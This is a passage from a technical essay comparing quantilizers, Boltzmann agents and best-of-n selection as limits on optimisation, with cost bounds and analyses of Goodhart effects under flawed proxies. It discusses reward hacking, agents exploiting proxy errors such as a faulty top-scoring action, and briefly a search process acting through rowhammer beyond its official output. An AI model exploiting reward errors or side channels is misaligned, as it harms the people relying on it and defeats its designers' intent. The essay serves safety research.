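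The cost bound also holds for this arrangement if the four attempts are fresh random draws from γ. An action a is among them with probability at most 4γ(a), so even a malicious chooser cannot choose it with higher probability. With a fixed list, as in itaibn0's argument, the maximiser always names the same plan, and the bound no longer holds. The two designs therefore score equally well but can differ in how much harm they can do.

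According to the comments, the two descriptions also suggest different machinery inside the system. A powerful search process might find a way to affect the world other than through its official output, for example through rowhammer, which corrupts computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Taylor's theorem limits the harm from the action that the quantilizer selects, but not from the computation that selects it.

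## How are the Boltzmann rule and quantilization related?

The Boltzmann rule and quantilization both get as much proxy utility as possible without moving too far from the base distribution, but they measure that distance differently. A Boltzmann agent limits the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of its density ratios, while a quantilizer limits the largest density ratio. Both quantities belong to the Rényi family of distances, and limits on the other members of the family produce soft rules that lie between the two.

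### Different averages of the density ratio

Write w(a) = p(a)/γ(a) for the density ratio of action a. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(p‖γ) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ p(a)·w(a)^(α−1).

This divergence is the logarithm of an average density ratio, taken over the agent's own choices, and the order α determines the type of average. As α approaches 1, the average becomes the geometric mean, which gives the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the ordinary mean. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and at order infinity the average is the largest ratio. For the three equally likely actions with utilities 0, 1 and 2, a Boltzmann agent at β = 1 has a geometric mean ratio of 1.31, an ordinary mean of 1.53 and a largest ratio of 2.00.

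Pichler and Schlotter (2018) prove in *Entropy Based Risk Measures* that the divergence never falls as the order rises. They also give a case where it stays constant, which has exactly the form of a quantilizer. Every action above the cutoff has the same ratio, 1/q, so all the averages equal 1/q. A quantilizer therefore has an effective share of q at every order, while a Boltzmann agent's effective share varies with the order.

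To find the best rule for an order between 1 and infinity, note that limiting D_α amounts to limiting Σ γ(a)·w(a)^α. Raising w(a) slightly uses up this allowance at a rate proportional to w(a)^(α−1). It also takes probability away from other actions, so the real gain is the amount by which U(a) exceeds some threshold t. At the optimum, the gain per unit of allowance is the same for every action the agent takes, which gives

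w(a) = constant · (U(a) − t)^(1/(α−1)) if U(a) > t, and 0 otherwise.

At order 2, the density ratio rises in a straight line from the threshold. At order 3 it follows a square root, and at order 11 a tenth root, which rises steeply just above the threshold and is then nearly flat. As the order α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and the curve becomes a quantilizer's step. As α goes to 1, the exponent grows without limit, the threshold falls without limit, and the curve becomes exp(βU), just as compound interest approaches exponential growth as it is compounded more often. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive rules of this form from a closely related family, the α-divergences, in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*.

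Pichler and Schlotter came to the same family from finance. An insurer that does not fully trust its probability model can calculate the highest expected loss under any model within a given Rényi divergence of its own. If the limit is on the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities, the result is the average of the worst fraction of losses, a standard risk measure called Average Value-at-Risk. If the limit is on the KL divergence, the result is the Entropic Value-at-Risk. With proxy utility in place of losses, these two numbers are the expected scores of a quantilizer and of a Boltzmann agent. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) still builds on Pichler and Schlotter's definition.

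### Draws, density ratios and cost

Rejection sampling, the search method that Ortega and colleagues use for the Boltzmann rule, can reproduce any rule whose density ratios have an upper limit M. The agent draws an action from γ and accepts it with probability w(a)/M. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, note that each draw then succeeds with probability 1/M, whatever the rule. If M is the largest density ratio, the expected number of draws equals that ratio, as in the earlier Boltzmann examples. For a quantilizer, the expected number is 1/q, because the agent draws until an action lands in the top fraction q.

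Carey's proof of the quantilizer's cost bound uses only the fact that no density ratio exceeds 1/q. Combining it with this count of draws gives a bound for Boltzmann agents too. If costs are never negative and N is the expected number of draws, then

expected cost of the agent ≤ N · expected cost under γ.

The same bound follows without density ratios. The agent takes one of the N actions it drew from γ, so the cost of that action cannot exceed the total cost of all the draws. On average, that total is N times the cost of a single draw, so the expected cost of the action taken is at most N times that of a single draw.

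So a Boltzmann agent that needs ten draws on average is at most ten times as harmful as base behaviour, just like a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But a quantilizer's designer chooses this factor, while a Boltzmann agent's average number of draws, N, depends on the scores. With the million normally distributed utilities, N was 2,400 at β = 2 and 120,000 at β = 4. N can never exceed exp(β·(Umax − average utility under γ)), but if the scores have no maximum, N can be infinite and the bound is then worthless. A fast agent can also have a large N. A language model trained to follow the Boltzmann rule produces its answer in one go, even if rejection sampling would have needed a million draws.

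When the ratios have no upper limit, an agent that searches by drawing can only approximate its target. Block and Polyanskiy work out how many draws bring the agent within ε of it, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than ε. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the answer is

- M draws if the largest ratio is M
- χ²/ε draws if the limit applies to the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the ordinary mean ratio minus 1
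- exp(KL/ε) draws if it applies to the KL divergence.

Suppose the agent should be within ε = 0.1 of its target, and each limit corresponds to an effective share of 10%, so M = 10, χ² = 9 and KL = log 10. The formulas then give 10, 90 and ten billion draws respectively. Block and Polyanskiy prove that some targets need nearly that many. A limit on the KL divergence therefore barely restricts how many draws the agent may need.

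In every case the agent only has to choose an action, which is easier than calculating the partition function Z. According to *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026), when the density ratio is bounded above, the number of samples needed to choose an action grows only with log(1/ε), while the number needed to estimate Z grows with 1/ε².

### Utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1

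If utility is uniform on [0, 1] under the base distribution and β = 10, then Z = (e¹⁰ − 1)/10 ≈ 2,203, so the largest density ratio is e¹⁰/2,203 ≈ 10. The agent's average utility is about 0.90, which is below the maximum by the temperature, 1/β = 0.1. Its KL divergence is 10 × 0.90 − log 2,203 ≈ 1.30, which corresponds to an effective share of e^(−1.30) ≈ 27%.

The table compares this agent with best-of-10 (draw ten actions and take the best), two quantilizers, and the order-2 rule, whose density ratio rises linearly. The last three columns give the density ratio averaged in the three ways.

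| Rule | Average utility | Geometric mean ratio | Ordinary mean ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 0.90 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.27 | 0.86 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.91 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Order-2 rule | 0.91 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Each of the three rules scores highest under its own limit. At the same KL divergence, the Boltzmann agent scores 0.90 and the quantilizer 0.86. At the same largest ratio, however, the quantilizer scores 0.95, because it takes every action in the top tenth ten times as often as the base distribution does, while the Boltzmann agent reaches that ratio only for the very best actions. At the same ordinary mean ratio, the order-2 rule scores 0.911 and the Boltzmann agent 0.900. Best-of-10 is not optimal under any of the three limits, although a Boltzmann agent with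 the same KL divergence would score only 0.0004 more.

The type of limit matters even when the effective share is the same. At an effective share of 10%, a limit on the KL divergence gives a Boltzmann agent with β = 27, an average proxy utility of 0.963 and a largest ratio of 27. The order-2 limit gives an average of 0.956 and a largest ratio of 15, and a limit on the largest ratio gives an average of 0.950 and a largest ratio of 10. With these scores, choosing the KL limit over the limit on the largest ratio nearly triples the largest ratio but raises average proxy utility by only 0.013.

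### What each limit insures against

Under any of these three limits, the designer can calculate a worst case for the agent's expected cost if they know certain facts about the cost under γ. Each limit requires different facts.

For the KL divergence, take the free-energy formula for a limited agent and put the cost c in place of the utility. The formula says that the average of c minus KL/s is at most (1/s)·log Σ γ(a)·exp(s·c(a)), for any positive number s. Therefore

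Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/s) · [KL(p‖γ) + log Σ γ(a)·exp(s·c(a))].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It is useful only if the average of exp(s·c) under γ is finite and not too large, so very high costs must be exponentially rare. If the cost has a normal distribution under γ with mean k and standard deviation σ, the best choice of s bounds the expected cost by k + σ·√(2·KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the corresponding limit on how far a model can raise its average reward, for any reward whose tails under the reference model are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The limit comes from these tails, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it.

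With the chi-squared divergence, the designer needs to know only the variance of the cost to bound the increase in expected cost over the base distribution. This increase is Σ γ(a)·(w(a) − 1)·(c(a) − k), which is at most √χ² · σ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound holds for any cost distribution with standard deviation σ, even if the average of exp(s·c) is infinite.

Limiting the largest ratio requires the least knowledge of how the cost is distributed. The cost must be non-negative and its average under γ must be at most k, but its variance can be infinite.

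| Limit on | Best rule | What the designer must know about the cost under γ | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Boltzmann | high costs are exponentially rare | k + σ·√(2·KL), if the cost is normal |
| Chi-squared divergence | density ratio rises in a straight line above a threshold | mean k, standard deviation σ | k + σ·√χ² |
| Largest density ratio | quantilizer | never negative, mean at most k | k/q |

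A quantilizer has all three guarantees, because its density ratio is at most 1/q, its KL divergence is log(1/q) and its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. With q = 0.1, its expected cost is at most k + 2.1σ if the cost is normal, k + 3σ if only the standard deviation is known, and 10k if the cost is merely non-negative. The designer can use the lowest of these whose assumptions hold. For instance, if σ is below 3k, knowing the variance gives a tighter bound than knowing the mean alone. A small KL divergence does not ensure all three guarantees, because the density ratio can still be enormous.

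### An imaginary opponent

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe the guarantee of the Boltzmann rule as a game. The agent picks its choice probabilities p. An imaginary adversary then subtracts an amount C(a) from the utility of each action a, but incurs a penalty of Σ γ(a)·exp(βC(a)). Ortega and Lee prove that maximising the free energy is equivalent to choosing p optimally in this game. Up to a constant, the adversary's best choice of C(a) is (1/β)·log w(a), so the subtraction is largest for the actions whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the base distribution.

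Brekelmans and colleagues turn the penalty into a condition on the costs, Σ γ(a)·exp(βC(a)) ≤ 1. The agent's expected true utility is at least its free energy for any cost that meets this condition. The Boltzmann rule has the highest free energy, so it has the best guarantee against these costs.

For the three actions at β = 1, the worst costs are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. Subtracting them from the utilities 0, 1 and 2 leaves each action worth 1.31, which is also the free energy. The agent is then indifferent between the actions, as is typical of a Nash equilibrium. With a quantilizer, the adversary is indifferent instead. It has a fixed average cost to distribute over the actions, and it makes no difference which actions above the cutoff it makes costly, because they all have the same density ratio.

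The condition also shows how little the KL divergence protects against a rare disaster. Under this condition, the adversary must offset costs on some actions with hidden benefits on others. Replacing the 1 on the right with exp(βκ) allows costs that are not offset, but lowers the guaranteed utility by κ. With β = 1 and κ = 1, the guarantee then covers up to 14.4 units of damage from an action of base probability one in a million, if no other action does any. The quantilizer's condition, with an average cost of at most 1, covers up to a million units from the same action. Raising β shrinks the set of covered costs further, as Brekelmans and colleagues show in their plots of this set.

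### A one-in-a-million action with an enormous score

Suppose an error in the proxy gives the earlier action, which has a base probability of one in a million and does 100,000 units of damage, a score far above all others. An agent whose limit corresponds to an effective share of 10% will then give this action as much probability as that limit allows.

| Limit | Highest probability of the action | Expected damage |
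|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most log 10 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 0.3% | 300 |
| Largest ratio at most 10 (quantilizer with q = 0.1) | 0.001% | 1 |

At a probability of 20%, the action's density ratio is 200,000. The KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of this ratio, about 12.2, by 0.2, which gives 2.4. The other actions are now slightly less likely and contribute −0.2, so the total is just within the limit of 2.3. The ordinary mean ratio uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so this action alone adds 0.2 × 200,000 = 40,000 to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise argues that the chi-squared divergence may be better than the KL divergence at preventing reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward function, because it penalises behaviour outside the base distribution more strongly.

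A fixed β does not even guarantee the 20%. If all other actions score 0 and the faulty one scores 20, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes the faulty action 99.8% of the time. As in the boat race, β times the gain in score (20) exceeds the log of the action's rarity (log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8). An agent with a limit on its KL divergence would have to lower β to 0.62 in this case, and to 0.012 if the action scored 1,000. The faulty action then uses up the entire limit. At such a low β, the agent hardly distinguishes between ordinary actions, so it does the rest of its work no better than the base distribution.

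The same calculation applies to an extremely good action, such as the one-in-a-million cure that a quantilizer hardly ever finds. If the proxy correctly gives the cure a huge score, an agent with the KL limit can find it one time in five. Neither limit distinguishes a real breakthrough from an error in the proxy, so which one is better depends on whether extreme scores are usually right. A designer who knows that they are has much less need for a quantilizer.

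### Quantilizers use only the ranking of scores

Changing the faulty score from 20 to 20 billion makes no difference to a quantilizer, because its choice depends only on the order of the actions. Any transformation that preserves the order, such as squaring positive scores or taking their logarithm, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A quantilizer therefore avoids β's problem with units, and a designer can use it with a proxy that ranks actions correctly but has no meaningful scale. But it also ignores real differences in size. If half of the top fraction scores 1 and the other half scores 1,000, it chooses from both halves equally often.

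This holds only when the designer fixes q directly. If the agent instead maximises its expected score minus (1/β) times the logarithm of its largest density ratio, the result is still a quantilizer, but β and the scores determine q. The best q is the one at which the average score of the top fraction exceeds the cutoff score by 1/β. With uniformly distributed scores and β = 10, this gives q = 0.2. With exponentially distributed scores of mean 1, the average excess is 1 at every cutoff, so the agent imitates the base distribution for any β below 1 and becomes a maximiser for any β above 1. A designer who wants a moderate amount of optimisation should therefore fix q rather than the weight of the penalty.

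A Boltzmann agent can also ignore the scale of the scores if it uses percentile ranks instead. Percentile ranks are uniform on [0, 1] whenever the scores vary continuously, so the earlier comparison applies to any such proxy. At β = 10, the agent's largest density ratio is always 10, even if the original scores have no maximum.

### Best-of-n and its soft version

Best-of-n depends only on the ranking too. Let x be an action's percentile rank, and assume that there are no ties. The best of n draws ranks at or below x only if all n of them do, which has probability xⁿ. The density ratio is the derivative of this, n·xⁿ⁻¹. It is largest at the top, where it equals n, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as under the base distribution. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the agent's choices gives

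KL = log n + (n − 1)·(average of log x) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log x averages −1/n. For n = 10 this is 1.40, and for large n the effective share is close to e/n.

Since xⁿ⁻¹ = exp((n − 1)·log x), best-of-n is itself a Boltzmann rule with inverse temperature n − 1 and utility log x, where x is the percentile rank. This explains why best-of-10 and the Boltzmann agent with β = 10 are so close in the table for uniform utilities.

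This formula for the KL divergence is in general only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers on language models treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-10 picks the better one 99.9% of the time, and the true KL divergence is 0.69, while the formula gives 1.40. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true value can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. The formula is therefore reliable for long texts if n is not too large, because each long text is very improbable. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact for rewards that vary continuously, if no two outputs have the same reward, and also gives a bound on the chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1),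 which is roughly n/2.

Best-of-10 gives the one-in-a-million action a probability of at most 0.001%, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If an agent draws m actions from γ and chooses each draw with probability at most h, no density ratio can exceed m·h. For best-of-10, m·h is 10 × 1 = 10. For the approximate quantilizer that draws 1,000 actions and picks one of the best 100 at random, it is 1,000 × 1/100, which is also 10. The approximation therefore keeps the exact quantilizer's cost bound. On average it reaches the 95th percentile, compared with the 91st for best-of-10, but it has to score a hundred times as many actions.

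Soft best-of-n combines the two ideas. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as follows:

1. Draw n actions from γ.
2. Choose one of them with probability proportional to exp(βU).

Soft best-of-n gives the base distribution at β = 0 and becomes ordinary best-of-n as β goes to infinity. If n goes to infinity at a fixed β, it becomes the Boltzmann rule. Adjusting β can raise the reward an agent gets at a given KL divergence. In the paper's example, three outputs have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n stays clearly below the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n is around 50, while soft best-of-n comes close to it if β is not too high for the number of draws.

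The number of draws needed to approximate the Boltzmann rule depends on its density ratios relative to the base distribution. The paper proves that the KL divergence of the Boltzmann rule from soft best-of-n is at most log(1 + v/n), where v is the variance of exp(βU) under γ divided by its squared mean. This is the chi-squared divergence of the Boltzmann rule from the base distribution. For uniform utilities at β = 10, v is 4, so the bound is 0.34 with 10 draws and 0.04 with 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also proves that soft best-of-n's expected reward falls short of the Boltzmann agent's by a fraction of at most M/(M + n). If some action has the full reward of 1, M is the largest density ratio minus one. In the uniform example M is 9, so with 100 draws the loss is at most about 8%.

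Soft best-of-n keeps the limit on the density ratio for any finite n, because the agent can only choose an action it has drawn. The designer can set β for ordinary choices and use n as a safeguard against faulty scores. With β = 1 and the one-in-a-million action that scores 20, a Boltzmann agent takes that action 99.8% of the time, but soft best-of-100 takes it at most one time in 10,000. Soft best-of-n would need about a million draws to behave like the Boltzmann agent.

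## When does softer choice give better results under a flawed proxy?

Whether an agent would do better with more or less selection depends on which actions the proxy overrates, and above all on what sort of action scores highest. The cost bounds do not determine this, because they only limit how much harm the agent can do.

For a Boltzmann agent there is an exact condition. When β rises slightly, each action's probability changes in proportion to how far its proxy utility lies above or below the agent's current average. It follows that

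dE[V]/dβ = Cov(U, V),

where E[V] is the average true utility and the covariance is over the agent's own choices at the current β. More selection therefore helps as long as higher scores go with higher true utility among the actions the agent already tends to take. A proxy can meet this condition among ordinary actions and fail it among extreme ones.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose that V and the cost c = U − V are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. The cost is now a random error that can have either sign. Since V and c have equal variance, an action with score u has an expected true utility of u/2. The best-scoring of a million actions has a score of about 6.9 and a true utility of about 3.4. That is half of what a designer who trusted the score would expect, but still much better than the average action, which is worth 0. A quantilizer with q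 = 0.1 gets only 1.24 on average, so softer choice gives worse results here.

Under the Boltzmann rule, the factor exp(βU) equals exp(βV)·exp(βc), so if V and c are independent, the rule reweights each separately. The agent's true utility then has the same distribution as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, with an average of β. However, the error doubles the KL divergence, because selecting for V adds β²/2 and selecting for c adds another β²/2 without increasing true utility. If the KL divergence is limited to K, the agent therefore reaches an average true utility of √K, compared with √(2K) for a perfect proxy.

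The same argument works for any independent error for which the average of exp(βc) is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives the general result: if the error is light-tailed and independent of V, the best policy under a KL penalty beats the base distribution in true utility, and its true utility has no upper limit as the penalty weakens. (This presupposes that V has no upper limit either.)

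### When the highest scores are mostly error

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for incomes or insurance losses. If an action scores 20 and both its true utility V and the error are normal, the likeliest explanation is that each contributes 10, because two fairly extreme values are more probable than one very extreme value. If the density of an error c instead falls as 1/c⁴ while V stays normal, an error of 20 is unusual but a true utility of 10 is practically impossible, so nearly the whole score must be error. At high scores u, the expected true utility is about 4/u, so it falls as the score rises, from 0.2 at a score of 20 to 0.1 at a score of 40.

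For independent errors, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* therefore advises against optimising too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, but recommends optimising fully if it is light-tailed. Exactly exponential tails are a borderline case. If the probability of large errors falls by a factor of e with each additional unit, and V is normal, the expected true utility levels off at 1 as optimisation increases.

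A cruder example shows where the turning point lies. Suppose V is standard normal as before, and the proxy is exact for 999 actions in 1,000. In the remaining one, a glitch adds a heavy-tailed error of at least 10 points to the score, whatever the action's true utility.

| q of the quantilizer | True utility with normal errors | True utility with rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
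| 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 0.002 | 2.24 | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 | 0 |

The proxy with glitches is better down to q = 0.01, but at q = 0.001 nearly every action above the cutoff has a glitch. The best value of q is about 0.0084. There, the action at the cutoff has the same true utility as the average of everything above it, so a stricter cutoff would discard actions that are better, on average, than those it keeps.

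### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the standard method of training language models on human feedback, which penalises KL divergence from the base model. They prove that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward without achieving more true utility than the base model.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An agent could follow the base distribution 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise pick an action that scores above a million. Its average proxy utility would then be over 1,000. Such actions make up about 10⁻¹⁸ of the base distribution, so the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10¹⁸), or about 0.04. The true utility hardly changes. By the agent's standards, it would be even better to pick an action that scores above 100 million one time in 10,000, because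 this raises the average score to over 10,000 and lowers the KL divergence to below 0.006.

The trick does not work when scores are normally distributed, because reaching a score of t takes a KL divergence of about t²/2, so the gain per unit of KL divergence shrinks as t grows. With a heavy tail, the gain per unit grows without limit, the sum Z in the Boltzmann rule is infinite at every β above zero, and the penalised objective has no best policy. A real computer has a finite list of outputs, so a best policy exists, but it may mostly choose the outputs with the biggest errors.

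"Catastrophic" here means that an agent loses all its improvement over the base distribution. Under independence, it does not do unboundedly worse than the base distribution. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the post's writers compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a second task loses its skill at the first but does not become much worse than random.

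Kwa and colleagues also adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of actual reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. But they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in real-world quantities. Trading profits are a likely example.

### Errors that depend on the true utility

Light tails protect the agent only if the error is independent of the true utility. Suppose the true utility V is standard normal and the error is normal with standard deviation 2. If the two are independent, an action with score u has an expected true utility of u/5. If instead the error affects only mediocre actions, those with V between −1 and 1, nearly all very high scores belong to mediocre actions, and the expected true utility levels off at 1 as u grows.

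*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and classifies the possible outcomes as the minimum acceptable score rises.

| Case | Among the actions above the minimum score |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | the proxy stays informative, and average true utility approaches its maximum |
| Benign | the correlation between proxy and true utility vanishes, but average true utility still approaches its maximum |
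| Weak | average true utility stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | average true utility approaches its minimum |

When the proxy's errors are normal and independent of true utility, selecting actions with high scores still raises average true utility. With equal variances, the correlation between U and V is 0.71 over all actions but only about 0.13 among those that score above 10, yet the average true utility of that high-scoring group is just over 5. A weak correlation among the top-scoring actions therefore doesn't show that selection has failed.

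Majka and El-Mhamdi show that related errors remain benign if V and c are jointly normal and V has the larger variance. Each extra point on the minimum score then adds about

[Var(V) + Cov(V, c)] / Var(U)

to the average true utility. If the error varies more than V, this slope can be negative. With a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with V, every extra point of proxy utility lowers the true utility by a quarter of a point. But a proxy like that already has a negative correlation with V among ordinary actions, and even a small sample would expose it. When everything is jointly normal, the relationship never changes sign at the extremes.

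Their example of the strong case has a heavy-tailed error that depends on the true utility, V. V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error tends to be larger when V is lower. This could happen in an office where the employees who do the least real work have the most time to improve their figures. In one version, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and actions that score above 100 have an average true utility of about 1/10,000. With a lighter tail of 1/t³, the average falls to 1/1,000,000, because such a large error is then possible only for an even lower V. Tail weight alone is therefore a poor guide when the errors are not independent of V.

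### Stopping before the proxy turns

An agent can also limit its optimisation by stopping early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces.

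An optimiser that starts inside this solid moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it can only slide along that face, which may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Each new face turns the optimiser further from its original direction.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, the true reward's direction might be θ from the proxy's on the other side, so the true reward could start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°. The optimiser should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its initial rate. This threshold is half the initial rate for θ = 30° and 87% of it for θ = 60°. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit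 of distance keeps shrinking along the path, no other stopping point on it guarantees a higher true reward.

They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world, they drew a random true reward and blended it with a second random reward to produce ten proxies of decreasing accuracy. One of their two measures of optimisation pressure was the Boltzmann rule, applied to the value of each action assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller for accurate proxies.

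In about four out of five experiments, reward would not have fallen anyway, so stopping early could only reduce it. The rule is useful where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. It also depends on the designer's assumption about the angle θ. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with unlimited optimisation.

### Too little pressure and too much

Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a maximiser does worse than an agent that knows nothing. They define catastrophic performance using two benchmarks. The first is the best an agent can do without any information about its environment or the designer's preferences. The second, which they expect to be far worse, is the result of competently optimising a reward unrelated to those preferences. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

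Their theorem is about how much information the proxy must contain to avoid this. The minimum number of bits is

(1/p) · KL(s‖r),

where p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability s, the safety threshold, and one that does so with probability r, which is roughly the value of a random outcome. If s = 0.5 and r = 0.001, this factor is only about 4 bits. But if no single outcome is achievable with a probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Identifying one safe outcome isn't enough, because it will probably turn out to be unachievable, and the proxy must then also get the next one right, and so on.

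The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is clearly false of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend it to groups of outcomes that all have the same value, with p now the chance of achieving the group that is easiest to achieve. They argue that this chance would still be tiny. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on whether a capable agent could almost always bring about some broad group of equally valuable outcomes, such as "the grid keeps running normally". If it could, 1/p would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only a few bits.

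In the second part of the paper, a KL penalty limits the agent, so the agent follows the Boltzmann rule over whole policies, with λ as the inverse temperature. The base distribution is uniform over the best policies available without information.

They prove that, however little information about the true reward is allowed, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero beat the uninformed benchmark, provided that some policies in the base distribution may turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. At λ = 0, the slope of true utility is that multiple times the variance of true utility among the base policies, consistent with the covariance condition at the start of this section. This slope is positive, so a small increase in λ helps. Under the first theorem, a proxy with so little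 information would lead an unrestricted maximiser to catastrophe, so a moderate λ beats both extremes. The theorem does not determine how large the best λ is or how much it improves true utility.

### Would a stricter test of the proxy help?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a proxy before use is not enough to make it safe for a maximiser. In one of the paper's models, a proxy passes the test if it seriously disagrees with the true utility on less than some small fraction of sampled states. However small that fraction is, some proxy passes and still leads a maximiser to the worst possible state, because its score has a narrow spike there. In another model, the proxy includes all the right things but weighs them wrongly. A restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may then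 sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Their simplest example is a railway junction with four possible settings, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to the humans. The last setting causes a crash. The proxy scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a score of 1. Suppose the base distribution gives the crash a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally. A Boltzmann agent then has an average true utility of 0.67 at β = 0 and 0.90 at β = 40. Above about β = 127, the crash is more likely than the best setting. At β = 200 the agent almost always causes the crash, and the average is below 0.001. If the base distribution made all four settings equally likely, average true utility would fall as soon as β rose above 0, because proxy and true utility would have negative covariance there.

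Cross and colleagues point out that they prove only that such proxies exist, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They recommend designs such as quantilizers, although their theorems cover only the limit as optimisation becomes unboundedly strong.

### How soft should the choice be?

The same kind of test is much more useful for a quantilizer. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, the test actions come from the base distribution, and the proxy overstates the true utility by more than a small tolerance on at most a fraction δ of them. A quantilizer picks one of these misjudged actions with probability at most δ/q, and the proxy overstates the utility of such an action by at most 1. The quantilizer's expected true utility is therefore at least its average proxy score, minus the tolerance, minus δ/q.

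If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the average score in the top fraction q is 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is highest at q = √(2δ). For δ = 1/10,000 this gives q ≈ 1.4%, and the guaranteed true utility is 0.986 minus the tolerance. Making bad errors a hundred times rarer lowers the best q only tenfold. To be 95% confident that δ is below 1 in 10,000, a designer needs about 30,000 test actions with no bad errors. Halving q requires δ to be four times smaller, which takes four times as many tests. The blog post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes that the amount of optimisation should depend on what the system knows about the utility function, and this calculation is one concrete version of that proposal.

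The test gives much less guidance on β. If only an agent's KL divergence is limited, then at the same effective share of 1.4% it could take misjudged actions up to 54% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the quantilizer.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can find the breaking point in advance. They argue that a trained model never meets its objective exactly, and that the objective never captures exactly what the developer wants. Without a mathematical description of the resulting gap, nobody can distinguish it from the kinds of gap that lead to collapse. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. But being unable to rule out a collapse is not evidence that one is likely. Independent light-tailed errors cause no collapse, and Karwowski and colleagues found none in most of their simulated worlds. The argument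 is most persuasive where a mistake would be irreversible, but it does not determine how strict the limit should be.

### Would a well-informed agent need to be soft?

In all these examples the agent treats the score as the true utility. A Bayesian agent that knew how the errors are distributed could instead calculate each action's expected true utility given its score, and take the action with the highest. With independent normal errors of equal variance, it would still take the top-scoring action, but would expect a true utility of only half the score. With rare glitches, it would ignore every score that only a glitch could explain and take the best of the remaining actions. On average it gets the utility it expects, because it has already allowed for the errors. Choosing at random would not raise its expected utility, since an average over several actions cannot exceed the best of them.

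The objection is correct for an agent whose beliefs about the errors are correct, but in practice those beliefs are estimates too. An agent that maximises expected utility under them will favour the actions they overrate, so the beliefs become a proxy and Goodhart's law applies to them. Adding beliefs about how accurate those beliefs are doesn't solve the problem, because the added beliefs are also estimates.

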